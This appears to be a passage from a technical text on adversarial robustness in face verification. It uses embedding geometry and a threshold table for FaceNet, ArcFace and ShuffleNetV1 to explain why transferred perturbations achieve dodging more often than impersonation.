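In face verification, the geometry of the embedding space makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose the attacker's embedding starts out identical to that of their own reference photograph and at right angles to the target's. A transferred perturbation then rotates it by an angle α. The two similarities become

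similarity to own reference = cos α

similarity to target = c · sin α

where c measures how closely the direction of the movement agrees with the direction of the target. Dodging depends only on how far the embedding moves. Impersonation also depends on c, and for a random direction in 512 dimensions, c is typically only about 0.04.

For example, a perturbation might reduce the similarity to the attacker's own photograph to 0.25. The table shows what would happen at three of RobFR's thresholds.

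| Network | Cosine threshold | Dodging | Value of c needed for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.42 | succeeds | 0.43 |
| ArcFace | 0.28 | succeeds | 0.29 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.19 | fails | 0.20 |

On FaceNet and ArcFace, a perturbation that moved the embedding in a random direction would be enough for dodging but almost never for impersonation. This fits Li and Shao's results for FaceNet, where transferred attacks achieved dodging about twice as often as impersonation. With a more lenient threshold, such as ShuffleNetV1's, impersonation needs less agreement and dodging is harder.

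A low match threshold can hide a mismatch between a convolutional network and a transformer. When Kim and colleagues used a ResNet to attack a ViT, the average similarity was 0.33, which is above the ViT's ordinary threshold of 0.23 but well below its strict threshold of 0.52. Only about 0.2 per cent of the generated faces passed the strict threshold.
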